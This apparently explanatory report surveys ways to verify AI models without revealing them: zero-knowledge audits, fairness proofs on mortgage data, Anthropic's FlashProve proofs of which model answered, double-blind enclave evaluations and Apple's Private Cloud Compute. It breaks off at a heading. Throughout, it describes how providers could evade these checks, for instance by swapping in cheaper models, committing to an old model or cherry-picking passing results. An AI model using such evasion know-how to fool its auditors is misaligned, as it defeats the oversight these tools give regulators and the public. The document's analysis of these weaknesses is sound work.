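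Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the cost of their system, ZkAudit, with that of the average financial audit of an S&P 500 company, which is $13 million. The comparison favors ZkAudit, because a financial audit covers a whole company and their film recommender had only about a million parameters. They acknowledge as major limitations that ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against tampered training data.

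Nobody has come close to proving the training of a leading language model this way. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey published in June 2026, still calls training "substantially harder" to prove than running a finished model. A large developer could therefore commit to its weights and prove test results long before it could prove where the weights came from. Until it can prove that, authors who want to know whether their books were used in training will have to trust the developer's list of training data.

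### Proofs for a bank's auditor

Two later designs come from finance, and their proofs go to an auditor or a bank examiner. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (October 2025) proposes ZKMLOps, a system for managing proofs as part of a company's normal software work. In its main example, a financial institution proves to an auditing company that a credit score came from the approved model and approved input data. The proof doesn't show that the score was accurate, that the model treats applicants fairly, or that the institution uses the approved model for its other customers.

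*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* reports that a proof for a credit model with 7,800 parameters took 0.74 seconds to make, roughly 100,000 times as long as running the model, and 0.15 seconds to check. Making a proof took less than 8 seconds for each of five image classifiers, the largest with 3.5 million parameters. That is surprisingly fast, since South and colleagues, who also used EZKL's software, needed 142 seconds for a model that does less than a hundredth as much calculation. According to the paper, the software padded all five classifiers to the same size, which explains why their times were almost equal but not why they were so short. Each classifier's time also comes from a single run, so the figure for the credit model is safer to rely on.

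### A fairness test on mortgage data

Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, designed proofs that a bank's lending model meets its examiners' requirements. The main one concerns the demographic-parity gap, the difference between the shares of white and nonwhite applicants that the model approves:

gap = | Pr(approve | white) − Pr(approve | nonwhite) |

The researchers trained a simple model on public records of US mortgage applications from 2022, using only income, loan size, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. They ran it on 32,768 applications in 32 batches. Proving each batch took about 4 seconds, for a total of two minutes, and checking every proof took less than 2 seconds. The proofs showed a gap of 6.2 percentage points, compared with a true gap of 6.5 points across all 102,477 applications held out of training.

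In the full design, the examiner supplies a random value that determines which applications the bank must use, so the bank can't pick flattering ones. The demonstration used a fixed value instead. Uddin and colleagues are unusually clear about such shortcuts. They demonstrate only three of the nine requirements they list: fairness, calibration (whether the model's predicted probabilities match what happened) and a rule for cleaning the data.

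The researchers added the cleaning rule after one batch repeatedly failed to finish. In its rows they found an application whose loan-to-value ratio was about 2,900 standard deviations from the average, probably because someone had entered a placeholder code. They capped extreme values, which changed the model and reduced the measured gap over the full set of held-out applications from 9.1 points to 6.5. A bank facing a limit of 8 points would have failed before the cleaning and passed after it. A proof can confirm that a bank followed the agreed cleaning rule, but a person had to read the data to discover that the bank needed one. The researchers have not yet tested how much the result depends on where they set the caps.

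The design's "SR117" refers to SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. The Federal Reserve replaced it with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) in April, four months before the design appeared. According to regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), another bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said that the new guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards" and that banks will face no supervisory criticism for not complying. Banks now have less reason to pay for a proof that they follow the guidance, though fair-lending law is a separate matter.

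### Which secrets the designs protect

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues describe a conflict between "business incentives to hide models and data" and "the societal need for algorithmic transparency". Their design is meant to serve both, and they suggest that secretive developers may lose customers. In the ZKMLOps example, the benefit to the financial institution is "preserving confidentiality and protecting intellectual property". Uddin and colleagues want supervision to work "without exposing bank intellectual property or customer data".

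Keeping the test data private can protect customers, because the files that banks use to test lending models usually contain real people's finances, and each additional person who reads them could leak them. But a proof also lets the bank withhold its model from its regulator. According to Uddin and colleagues, banks now sometimes send examiners the weights and the test data, so an examiner who accepted a proof instead would lose that access. They say the proof should replace only the step in which examiners recalculate a reported figure. A regulator that adopted the design could write that limit into its rules.

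The mortgage records that Uddin and colleagues used are public because lenders have to report them. Anyone can already calculate how often lenders turned down white and nonwhite applicants, and compare the rates across places or incomes. A proof could add to these records, since it allows a model to be tested before any real applicant faces it, but it would be a poor replacement for them.

Few AI developers let strangers query their training data, so outsiders would learn something new from almost any answer given through ZkAudit, and they could check the answer themselves. The developer keeps its weights and data secret, and may gain a selling point. Of the four designs, ZkAudit offers citizens the most, provided that developers agree to answer.

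### What a pass should guarantee

A certified model can score over 99% on the audit data but under 30% on fresh samples from the same source, as Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026).

Luck and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger guarantee, which is that a model that passes will also do well on new samples from the same source, within a stated margin. To provide it, the auditor must choose the test samples independently of the model and its training data, so the developer has to commit to the model before seeing them. Let *t* be the error rate that the auditor wants to allow, *δ* a safety margin and *n* the number of fresh samples. The auditor passes the model if its measured error rate is at most *t* + *δ*. The chance of passing a model whose true error rate is above *t* + 2*δ* is then at most

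2*e*^(−2*nδ*²)

With 10,000 samples and a margin of 2 percentage points, that probability is less than 0.1%. In the invented example, the developer had only 1,000 questions and needed 950 correct answers, a measured error rate of at most 5%. If *t* is zero and *δ* is 5 points, a model that is right less than 90% of the time would pass with a probability of at most 1.3%. A regulator that certifies "95% correct" on 1,000 fresh questions should therefore rely on an accuracy closer to 90%.

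Even this guarantee covers only the source that the samples came from. A model that answers textbook questions well may do worse on questions from worried parents. The guarantee also covers only average performance, so the model could get every question about children's doses wrong if those questions are rare enough. And it doesn't extend to properties that an auditor can't test with sample questions, such as whether the training method protected the people in the data, a problem that Luck and colleagues leave open.

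Fresh samples are also a continuing expense, because the developer normally sees the questions during the audit and the auditor needs new ones next time. For medical questions, someone with medical training also has to write new answers. Luck and colleagues mention two alternatives. The auditor could use further cryptography to keep the questions hidden, which takes more computation, or it could keep testing the model on users' real queries. Testing on real queries would give auditors a reason to want people's conversations, which the newspapers and OpenAI fought over.

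### Is it compliance theater?

These problems are not flaws in the mathematics, but Uddin and colleagues warn that a limit set too loosely would produce "cryptographically-verified false assurance".

A test can also be too weak to detect violations reliably. Suppose the limit for the approval gap is 5 percentage points and a bank's true gap is 7. In simulations by Uddin and colleagues, a statistical test on 32,768 applications caught the violation 89% of the time, but a test on 1,024 applications caught it only 13% of the time. A bank could publish a valid proof for either test, and most people who saw the certificate would not know how much the number of applications mattered.

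In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) describes a similar problem with cryptographic software that carries computer-checked proofs of correctness. The proofs had missed thirteen vulnerabilities, nine of them in code the proofs didn't cover. One caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi blames developers for not making clear where the proofs stop. But the code was open source, so anyone could inspect the unproved parts, which outsiders couldn't do with a sealed AI model.

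The charge that these audits are theater is fair when a developer and its certifier choose an easy test and present a pass as evidence that the model is safe. It is much less convincing when the question is narrow. An author who wants to know whether a particular book was in the training data, for example, needs a proof that answers exactly that question. Whether the charge is fair therefore depends a lot on who writes the audit function, and ZkAudit's designers would let outsiders write it.

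This would be an improvement on a fixed test. The commitments stay in place, so people could test the same model years later for problems nobody had considered at its release. Pediatricians could send 500 questions about drug doses and get a score the developer couldn't fake. But they would still need to suspect a problem first. Nathaniel Adams found the hidden function in New York's DNA program by reading the code, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing a test for it without knowing it was there.

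### A right to ask

ZkAudit does not force the developer to answer. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues admit that if an audit function printed out the training data, the developer "may choose to not participate". Refusing would then be reasonable, but a developer could use the same excuse to avoid a question that was merely embarrassing.

Someone other than the developer therefore has to decide whether a refusal is justified. The European Union's procedure for platform data is a possible model, because a regulator decides and the platform has to justify its objections. The three American state laws on frontier AI give outsiders no comparable right. Reviewing audit functions might be easier than vetting researchers. An audit function is a program, so the regulator can read it to see exactly what it will release, and who requested it matters little if the output is harmless.

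Outsiders would also have to reveal what they are looking for, because the developer must run their function. The news publishers refused to hand OpenAI their search terms for this reason. Outsiders can't write a function that examines the weights unless they know the model's architecture and the format of its data. ZkAudit reveals the architecture, but a developer that considers it a trade secret might refuse to take part.

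### What repeated questions leak

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but several answers together can reveal much more. In the invented example, the regulator knows only that the score was between 950 and 1,000. Six more questions like "Was it at least 975?" would reveal the exact score, because six answers can distinguish 64 scores and only 51 are possible.

Uddin and colleagues calculate that a bank that proved ten requirements every quarter would leak at most 40 bits a year, far too little for anyone to reconstruct its model. Their demonstration leaks more because it publishes counts for each racial group in every batch instead of a single pass or fail. The counts would be more useful to an examiner, but they might also be more useful to a rival.

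Counting bits makes sense for protecting the weights of a large model, which consist of billions of numbers, but it protects people poorly, because one bit is enough to confirm that a named patient's record is in the training data. For questions about personal data, the developer could add random noise to each answer, as Facebook did with its dataset for academics, and prove that it had added the right amount. The privacy losses, measured by *ε*, still add up. If each answer has an *ε* of 0.1 and the agreed total is 1, the developer can answer ten questions and must then refuse any others, regardless of their merit.

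### Who pays for the proofs

South and colleagues suggest that the developer could pay for proofs when the law requires an audit. In other cases, users who doubt an answer could pay for a proof of which model produced it, and collect a reward if the developer fails the check. For a check that costs *c*, they propose a reward of *c*/*p*, which covers the users' costs on average if *p* is the share of checks that the developer fails. If a check costs $10 and the developer fails one in a hundred, the reward would be $1,000. But if the checks keep the developer honest, it never fails one, and the users lose money on every check.

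Larger audits, with a new set of test questions, would cost more upfront and need larger rewards. South and colleagues expect civil liberties organizations to request some of them. These groups might be able to afford the prices that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues reported for small models, but the models they care about are thousands of times larger. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still called zero-knowledge proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. Running the audit function in an enclave would cost less, but it requires trusting the chip maker.

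A legislature could also require large developers to pay for a fixed number of outside audit functions each year. The quota would also limit how much information the answers leak. Outsiders would compete for places, so the regulator would need to publish a rule for choosing among them, such as a lottery or a preference for questions that no earlier test had covered.

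## Anthropic's FlashProve and proof of which model answered

ZkAudit could let pediatricians test a committed model on drug doses, but a parent who reads an answer in the company's app still can't tell whether that model wrote it. FlashProve, a prototype released on November 2, 2026, can prove which model wrote a short answer. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the blockchain company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. "Provable inference" means running a trained model in a way that allows such a proof.

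Anthropic gives two examples of cheating: a routing service that secretly passes a request to a cheaper model, and an attacker who alters the reply. Other researchers suspect the provider itself. *NANOZK*, another proof system from 2026, is meant to catch providers that charge for their best model but run a cheaper one, heavily compress the best one, or return stored answers. FlashProve's mathematics can expose cheating by any of these parties, including Anthropic.

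### From the weights to a proof

FlashProve works like this:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. A user sends a prompt, and the provider's model answers it.
3. Afterward, the provider works through the calculation again and makes a proof that the committed weights produce that answer. It can collect many requests and prove them together.
4. The user, or anyone else who has the text, the proof and the commitment, runs a program that accepts or rejects the proof.

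The result is a zkSNARK, a publicly checkable zero-knowledge proof that is short compared with the calculation it covers. Its length matters because the model in Anthropic's test does roughly 17 trillion multiplications for a request of the maximum length. The coloring puzzle would be unworkable for a calculation of that size.

FlashProve builds its proofs from hash functions. In proofs of this family, the prover writes the calculation out as a long table and encodes it so that a single false step spoils a large share of the encoded entries. The prover commits to the entries with a tree of hashes, much as a crypto exchange commits to its customers' balances, and opens a few of them for the checker. A hash of the commitments determines which entries are opened, so the prover can't pick them and the checker doesn't have to be present. If a false calculation spoiled half the entries, the chance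 that 100 random checks would all miss it is 1 in 2^100. These proofs also don't need a secret starting value, which somebody could rig.

The prover mixes random numbers into the table, so the few entries it opens reveal nothing about the weights. Each proof probably uses up some of this randomness, which would explain why one commitment covers only about 16 million requests.

### The test on Llama 4 Maverick

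Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that Meta lets anyone download. The model uses only about 17 billion of those parameters for each token, and FlashProve has to prove only that part. Pogorelec (2026) gives the results in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Committing to the weights took about 39 minutes. A single H100, an Nvidia data center chip, then proved about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was 18.78 megabytes, and checking it on an ordinary processor took about 17 seconds with 24 threads, or 21 seconds with one thread.

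That speed depends on proving 24 requests at once, which takes nearly four minutes. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that a request proved on its own runs at only 17 tokens per second, so a full-length one takes about a minute.

Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times as much when the ordinary server was at its heaviest load. At the lower figure, a full-length request takes an eighth of a second of GPU time to run and nine seconds to prove. The comparison is a little uneven because the proofs used a version of the model with 4-bit weights, while the ordinary server used 8-bit numbers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also describes the ordinary figure as the time the server takes to process a text, which is normally less per token than the time it takes to generate one. If so, the multiple for generating an answer would be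 lower.

### Short texts and whole numbers

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, or roughly 750 English words, including the prompt. Within that limit, the proof covers every token of the answer. A parent who pasted in a long medicine leaflet and asked about it would probably get no proof.

A more basic problem is that FlashProve, like most earlier systems, proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while AI companies normally run their models with floating-point numbers, which the chip rounds during the calculation. The two versions usually agree, but when two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer. An honest provider that had used the ordinary version would then be unable to prove its answer. It could serve the whole-number version instead, but that would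 mean changing its product.

If an honest provider can fail to produce a proof, the user can't tell whether a missing proof means the provider switched models or was unlucky with rounding. A provider that did switch models can then blame rounding. Song adds that the failures also leak information, because whether a proof exists depends on the hidden calculation.

Song also notes that FlashProve requires the model either to always choose the most likely token or to draw its random choices from a fixed seed. Chatbots normally use fresh randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Like ZkAudit, FlashProve reveals the model's architecture, though Llama 4 Maverick's was already public.

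### How fast the cost is falling

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026), citing a 2024 system, reported that zero-knowledge checks of language models take thousands of times as much computation as ordinary inference, and described them as infeasible for large models. Constantin (2026), citing Anthropic's post, reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number of tokens when it works in batches.

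Companies have also started to sell this kind of proof. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes the August launch of Attestable, a startup with $20 million in funding. Attestable accepts texts of up to 16,000 tokens, far more than FlashProve, but it also relies on whole-number arithmetic, a limitation it calls temporary. It labels its speed measurements alpha results. *DeepProve*, by a team led by Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), describes another system of the same name. Many of the team are at the company Lagrange Labs.

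Song, an independent researcher, tried to remove the whole-number version altogether. In FlashProve-Next, the provider serves its normal model and records what it computes. It later proves that a random sample of the steps was correct to within a rounding tolerance. The two systems make very different compromises:

| | FlashProve | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters |
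| What the proof checks | Every step | A random sample of steps |
| Arithmetic | Whole numbers | As served to users |
| Proving time compared with ordinary inference | 72 to 94 times | About 1,000 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB | 150 MB |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds | 12 seconds |

The gap between proving a reply and generating it is even larger than it looks, because Song's baseline was a single request on a consumer graphics card, which is an inefficient way to run a model. The proof in the table took 65 minutes and covered the prompts, 116 tokens of hidden reasoning, and only 10 visible tokens of reply. A newer version took seven and a half minutes on a bigger card with a smaller sample, but Song hasn't yet proved that it keeps the weights hidden.

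Sampling also lets some cheating through. Song's default is 105 random checks in each of three parts of the work, with the limit for false work set at one half. A provider that falsified half of one part would escape detection with a probability of 1 in 2^105 per attempt, negligible even after billions of billions of attempts. But a provider that falsified slightly less than half would be within the limit and could do so on every reply. Lowering the limit to a tenth requires 691 checks in each part and about 6.6 times as much computation for proving.

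The tolerance must also be set carefully, because it determines which providers look dishonest. Song found that a common default setting in PyTorch, the software that runs many models, pushed honest calculations outside the tolerance. In two kinds of layer, three quarters of the rows tested while the model was processing a prompt failed.

### Asking the 1,001st question

In the invented example, a journalist could verify that a committed model had scored at least 950 but couldn't ask it anything else. If the developer attached proofs to the model's ordinary answers, any customer could ask the committed model anything and publish answers that the developer couldn't disown. Critics also couldn't invent a damning answer, because they couldn't make a valid proof for it.

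Pediatricians with 500 questions about drug doses would no longer need the developer to run an audit function. They would ask the questions through the app or the API and grade the answers themselves. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove 500 requests of the maximum length in about 80 minutes. The proofs would take up 9.4 gigabytes, and a reader with a good computer could check them all in under two and a half hours. The pediatricians would have to publish their questions with the answers, but unlike with ZkAudit, the developer wouldn't know beforehand that it was being tested.

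Constantin reports that Anthropic expects independent evaluators to use the same proofs to confirm that the model they are testing is the one in service. If the proofs from the evaluator's session and from a parent's chat both match one commitment, the same weights produced both sets of answers, so nobody has to ask the developer whether it swapped the model after the test.

A cryptographic proof works even if the developer is willing to lie, but the researcher still depends on the developer to provide it, because only someone with the weights can make one. If a developer published a commitment and then refused to prove anything, outsiders would be no better off than before. *Beyond Training* found that most of the tools for governing models in use are ready only if the company running the model cooperates, and it lists lying about which model is in use among the ways a company might cheat.

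A law or a contract could require proofs on demand without requiring one for every answer. Proving one answer in a hundred would raise the provider's GPU time by about 72%, while proving one in a thousand would raise it by about 7%. If a provider secretly sent 5% of its answers to a cheaper model, there is a 0.6% chance that 100 random checks would all miss it. The checks only work if the provider doesn't know in advance which answers users will check, and FlashProve suits this because it makes proofs after the answer. Users could send back the text they wanted proved, so the provider wouldn't need to store everyone's conversations.

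Song explains that a checker who has the weights, the full text and the random seed can run the model again and compare the outputs. An auditor working under a duty of confidence could do this with roughly the computation each original answer took, rather than 72 times as much. The auditor could also examine the weights in other ways, but the public would have to trust the auditor.

### The same weights, different instructions

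Two people can get very different behavior from the same weights because a provider usually places hidden instructions before the user's prompt and may run separate filters on the answer. An evaluator could test a model that had been told to be careful with medical questions while the public used the same model without that instruction. A commitment to the weights alone would match in both cases. Song's design also commits the provider to the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens, although the first version leaves out the filters.

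The proof also can't show whether the model is safe. It works equally well for a model that gives dangerous advice about children's medicine, so it helps with safety only if somebody has tested the committed model. It doesn't show how the weights were produced either. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang treat training as a separate problem in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, and point out that rules based on the amount of computing used in training now rely on companies' own reports.

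Outsiders never receive answers from models that a company uses only internally, so they cannot ask for a proof, and the company has no reason to publish a commitment. Anthropic suggests that provable inference could help verify limits on the pace of AI development, but that would have to cover computers the public never interacts with.

### A checker built by the company it checks

It is awkward for an AI developer to supply the tool that would catch AI developers cheating. Anthropic has partly addressed this by publishing the code and a description of the protocol under an open license, so anyone can inspect the checking program or write another one from the description.

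Two programs for checking the system's proofs already exist. One is written in C++ and is for everyday use. The other is slower and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. A proof in Lean establishes that this second program accepts only statements covered by the system's security theorem, and the two programs agreed on every test proof. Constantin reports that Claude helped build the system and that the team used Lean partly because Claude's choices can be hard to audit.

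Pogorelec notes that FlashProve exists in three versions, the paper, the protocol in Lean and the working code, and that Anthropic doesn't promise they match. To check, somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare the versions. Kobeissi complained that developers of verified software had failed to make clear where their proofs stopped, and Anthropic has at least made that clear for FlashProve.

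Nobody has formally verified the program that makes the proofs. The risk falls mainly on the company that owns the weights, because a faulty prover might leak them but can't make a sound checker accept a false claim. Song also points out that the zero-knowledge property has no formal proof yet for requests proved in batches. That gap, too, is mainly a risk to the company.

Open code doesn't affect which model the developer commits to. A commitment is a string of characters that doesn't include the model's name, so a developer could commit to last year's model, advertise it as this year's, and produce valid proofs indefinitely. It could also offer proofs for a small, well-behaved model and none for its most capable one. Evaluators can expose a mislabeled model by publishing their results next to the commitment for the model they tested. Only a regulator or a customer with bargaining power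 can do much about a developer that leaves its most capable model without proofs.

Updates cause a similar difficulty. Even a small change to the weights requires a new commitment, and the old test results no longer apply. But users would at least see that the model had changed. At present a provider can alter a model without telling anyone, leaving customers to argue about whether the answers have become worse.

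### Not yet in Claude

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's model and described the release as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". As of early December 2026, there is no sign that Claude's answers come with proofs. The current prototype's limit of 1,024 tokens would rule out many of them, and using it would require Anthropic to reveal Claude's architecture. Anthropic could publish a commitment to Claude's weights before solving either problem. This wouldn't prove anything about today's answers, but it would bind Anthropic to one set of weights for any later audit or lawsuit.

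## Enclaves for testing models and for protecting Apple's users

A FlashProve proof takes at least 72 times as much GPU time as the answer it covers. Running a model in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip adds less than 5%, according to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), which cites Nvidia. Companies can already run commercial models in enclaves.

Companies have used sealed hardware for two different purposes. AI developers and outside evaluators have loaded a secret model and secret test questions into the same enclave, so the developer's model stays hidden during the test. Apple runs AI requests from iPhones on sealed servers so that its own staff can't read the requests, but it has to publish the software those servers run. Apple seals the whole server, not just part of a processor, but attestation works in much the same way.

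### A rehearsal with GPT-2

An evaluator testing a company's model usually sends questions through the company's API, where the company can read them. The evaluator could ask for the weights instead, but Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no developer that has handed over a leading model's weights to keep a test secret. With an enclave, the company can load its weights and the evaluator can load its questions into a machine that neither can look inside.

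OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for working with sensitive data, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a rehearsal in which neither side risked a real secret. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, as a stand-in for its confidential tests. The rehearsal went like this:

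1. Each side gave the other a mock version of its file, with invented contents in the right format.
2. A researcher wrote test code using the mock files and submitted it, along with rules on how it could use the real ones and who would get the result.
3. Both organizations read and approved the code, and could check the enclave's attestation.
4. The model and the questions went over encrypted connections to an enclave in Microsoft's cloud. The code ran, the result went to the researcher who had started it, and the enclave shut down.

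The process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing, reading and approving. The write-up includes these times but no scores, which would have meant little because the test used only GPT-2 and five rows of biology data.

The researcher could see the model's architecture, and both sides could read all of the test code. This was harmless with GPT-2, but a developer would not accept it for a model whose design is a trade secret.

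### Testing Gemini on hidden questions

In the summer of 2026, Google let two evaluators test a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in enclaves on its own cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit founded that January to audit AI companies, used questions that no model had ever processed. They came from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the replies.

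This was harder than the rehearsal because the code was secret too. Google doesn't want outsiders to read the program that runs Gemini, but without reading it, AVERI couldn't rule out that the program would copy AVERI's questions and send them to Google. Any secret program consists of small operations that are not secret, such as adding two lists of numbers. OpenMined's solution therefore lets each side black out parts of its code if an automatic checker confirms that those parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The other side can then approve the code without reading those parts.

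The pilot with AVERI fell short of this design. In the pilot, "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted", because that would have required Google to rebuild the program from open-source components, which the team considered too much work. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and check that they get the same fingerprint, because each build includes a private signing key. Google's own services both signed and verified the attestation.

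AVERI therefore depended on Google for the model's code, the machine, the operating system and the attestation. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report, which all three also signed, supports the weaker claim that Google would have had to cheat to see the prompts. This is still an improvement on the API, where the prompts arrive in readable form and only a contract and Google's own logging rules stop it from keeping them.

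The public learned nothing about Gemini's safety. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI decrypted and graded the replies itself and gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a score. Trask, Messing and colleagues don't describe a public commitment to the weights, so outsiders couldn't have matched a published score to the model Google's customers use.

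Not everyone involved was independent. Trask, the lead author, is affiliated with Google and OpenMined. AVERI took no payment for the work and refuses cash from leading AI companies, but MINT Research notes that AVERI accepts API credits from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

Arrangements like this may become more common. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards. Those standards could settle questions the pilots left open, including who verifies the attestation and who sees the score.

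### Why the questions are secret

Evaluators hide their questions partly because a model trained on them may repeat memorized answers. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a study of 31 models that, in their reading, found strong evidence of this for roughly half. Another study they cite found that training on test questions inflates scores, more so for larger models.

Some test questions are also dangerous in themselves. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen more contagious has to ask about the difficult steps, so anyone who reads the questions learns what those steps are, and the answer key would be even more dangerous to reveal.

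These two reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. If exposure is the only worry, the evaluator can publish a commitment to the questions before the test and release them once they are retired, so outsiders can judge their quality. MLCommons can do this because it keeps prompts in reserve to replace used ones. Dangerous biology questions have to stay sealed, so someone the public trusts must read them on its behalf. In both cases, the evaluator can describe the topics and release a few harmless examples. AILuminate has named hazard categories and a practice set, so outsiders know roughly what it tests.

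A developer can still pick its best result when the test questions are hidden. Trask, Messing and colleagues mention a leading lab that tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the top scorer. MINT Research identifies the lab as Meta. The hypothetical developer that needed 950 correct answers out of 1,000 could do something similar. A model that is right 94% of the time has about a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tested 27 such versions, each on fresh questions, the chance that at least one passed would be over 90%. If it could keep the failures confidential, as Google could have done with a bad report from AVERI, the public would see only the passing result.

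### Attestable Audits and a public record

A design from the University of Cambridge would put each result in a public log. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, assume that the developer will not share its weights, and that the auditor will share its questions only with a regulator. Their procedure is:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
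2. An enclave starts up, creates an encryption key and publishes an attestation that covers both its software and the key.
3. The developer encrypts its model with that key and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the code and questions.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result. It publishes the result in a public log, with fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions.
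5. Later, a user sends a question to an enclave that is meant to run the same model. The enclave checks the model's fingerprint against the log and stops if they differ. Otherwise it returns an answer with an attestation that links the question, the answer, the model and its test result.

The last step uses hardware, rather than mathematics as FlashProve does, to prove that an answer came from the audited model. A parent who got dangerous advice about a child's medicine could prove to a regulator that the audited model gave it, which would be evidence that the audit missed something.

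The log also makes it harder for a developer to drop a bad result, since the enclave publishes the result without the developer's approval. A developer that hosted the enclave could still switch it off before it reported, so someone would need to follow up on tests that started but never finished.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud that held no real secrets. They tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a public model with 8 billion parameters, on three public benchmarks of 500 questions each. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model in the enclave got 51.4% right, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. It gave toxic replies in 2.4% of cases, compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed model. An auditor who certified the compressed model would therefore be certifying a slightly different product from the one in service. The design includes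 a step that proves the certified model is a compressed copy of the one in service, but this doesn't prove that the two behave alike.

The prototype was slow because Amazon's enclaves had no GPU. It produced fewer than 2 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Schnabl and colleagues list prices of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a factor of about 48. They give the factor as 21.7, but that matches their figure for the same kind of processor without an enclave. Enclaves that include a GPU, like the one Google used for Gemini, remove most of the extra cost.

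Attestable Audits would give the public a score and a way to connect it to the model in use, which is more than the public got from the Gemini pilots. The public still wouldn't see the questions, have any say in choosing them, or get a breakdown of the score.

### How an iPhone checks Apple's servers

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, such as summarizing a long document. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* promises that personal data sent to these servers is not accessible to anyone but the user, including Apple. The phone enforces the promise as follows:

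1. Apple enters the fingerprint of each release of its server software in a public log. It can add entries, but it can't change or remove old ones without detection.
2. When the phone needs help with a request, it gets attestations from several servers. Each contains the fingerprint of the software the server is running and a public key that belongs to that server.
3. The phone checks that each attestation is genuine and that the fingerprint is in the log.
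4. It encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it. If none passes, the phone sends nothing.
5. The server answers the request and deletes it.

Suppose a government ordered Apple to install software that copied certain people's requests. Phones would not send anything to the altered servers until Apple had publicly logged the new software's fingerprint, which would let everyone see that the software had changed. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, called the details "pretty extraordinary" and was most impressed by the logging requirement, because it applies to code that Apple hasn't written yet.

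No one can tell from a fingerprint what the software does, so Apple also promised to publish the software of every production build, as 9to5Mac reported. In October 2024, Apple added tools for examining the software. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) explains that anyone with a suitable Mac can inspect the releases, check the log for consistency, start a release in a simulated server, and modify it to see how it behaves. Apple's published source code includes the program on the phone that checks the servers and, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the program that filters the servers' logs to avoid accidentally revealing personal data.

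Apple also pays people who find flaws. The top reward is $1 million, for getting a server to run any code the attacker likes with any permissions, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*. Apple will consider paying for any security problem with a significant impact, even one outside the listed categories. The reward program comes closer to outside examination than anything in the model tests, because researchers choose what to look for.

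Researchers still can't check everything. Mithril Security, which sells a competing product, calls the system only partially verifiable in *Apple Announcing Private Cloud Compute*, because Apple promised to release most of the finished programs but only some of the security-critical source code. Researchers have to work out the rest from machine code, which is slow. Schnabl and colleagues compare their design to Apple's on the basis that anyone can rebuild the exact software, but rebuilding a program requires all of its source code. Apple also states in its current bounty rules that the server software has no beta releases, so outsiders can't examine a trial version before the software starts handling real requests.

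The secrecy in Apple's system protects users, mainly from Apple itself. Outsiders gained a good deal compared with the disclosure baseline, because an ordinary cloud service publishes none of its server software. They learned how the servers handle data, but they can't tell from the log how the model behaves, such as whether it summarizes emails accurately or treats some users worse than others.

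### Google's and Meta's versions
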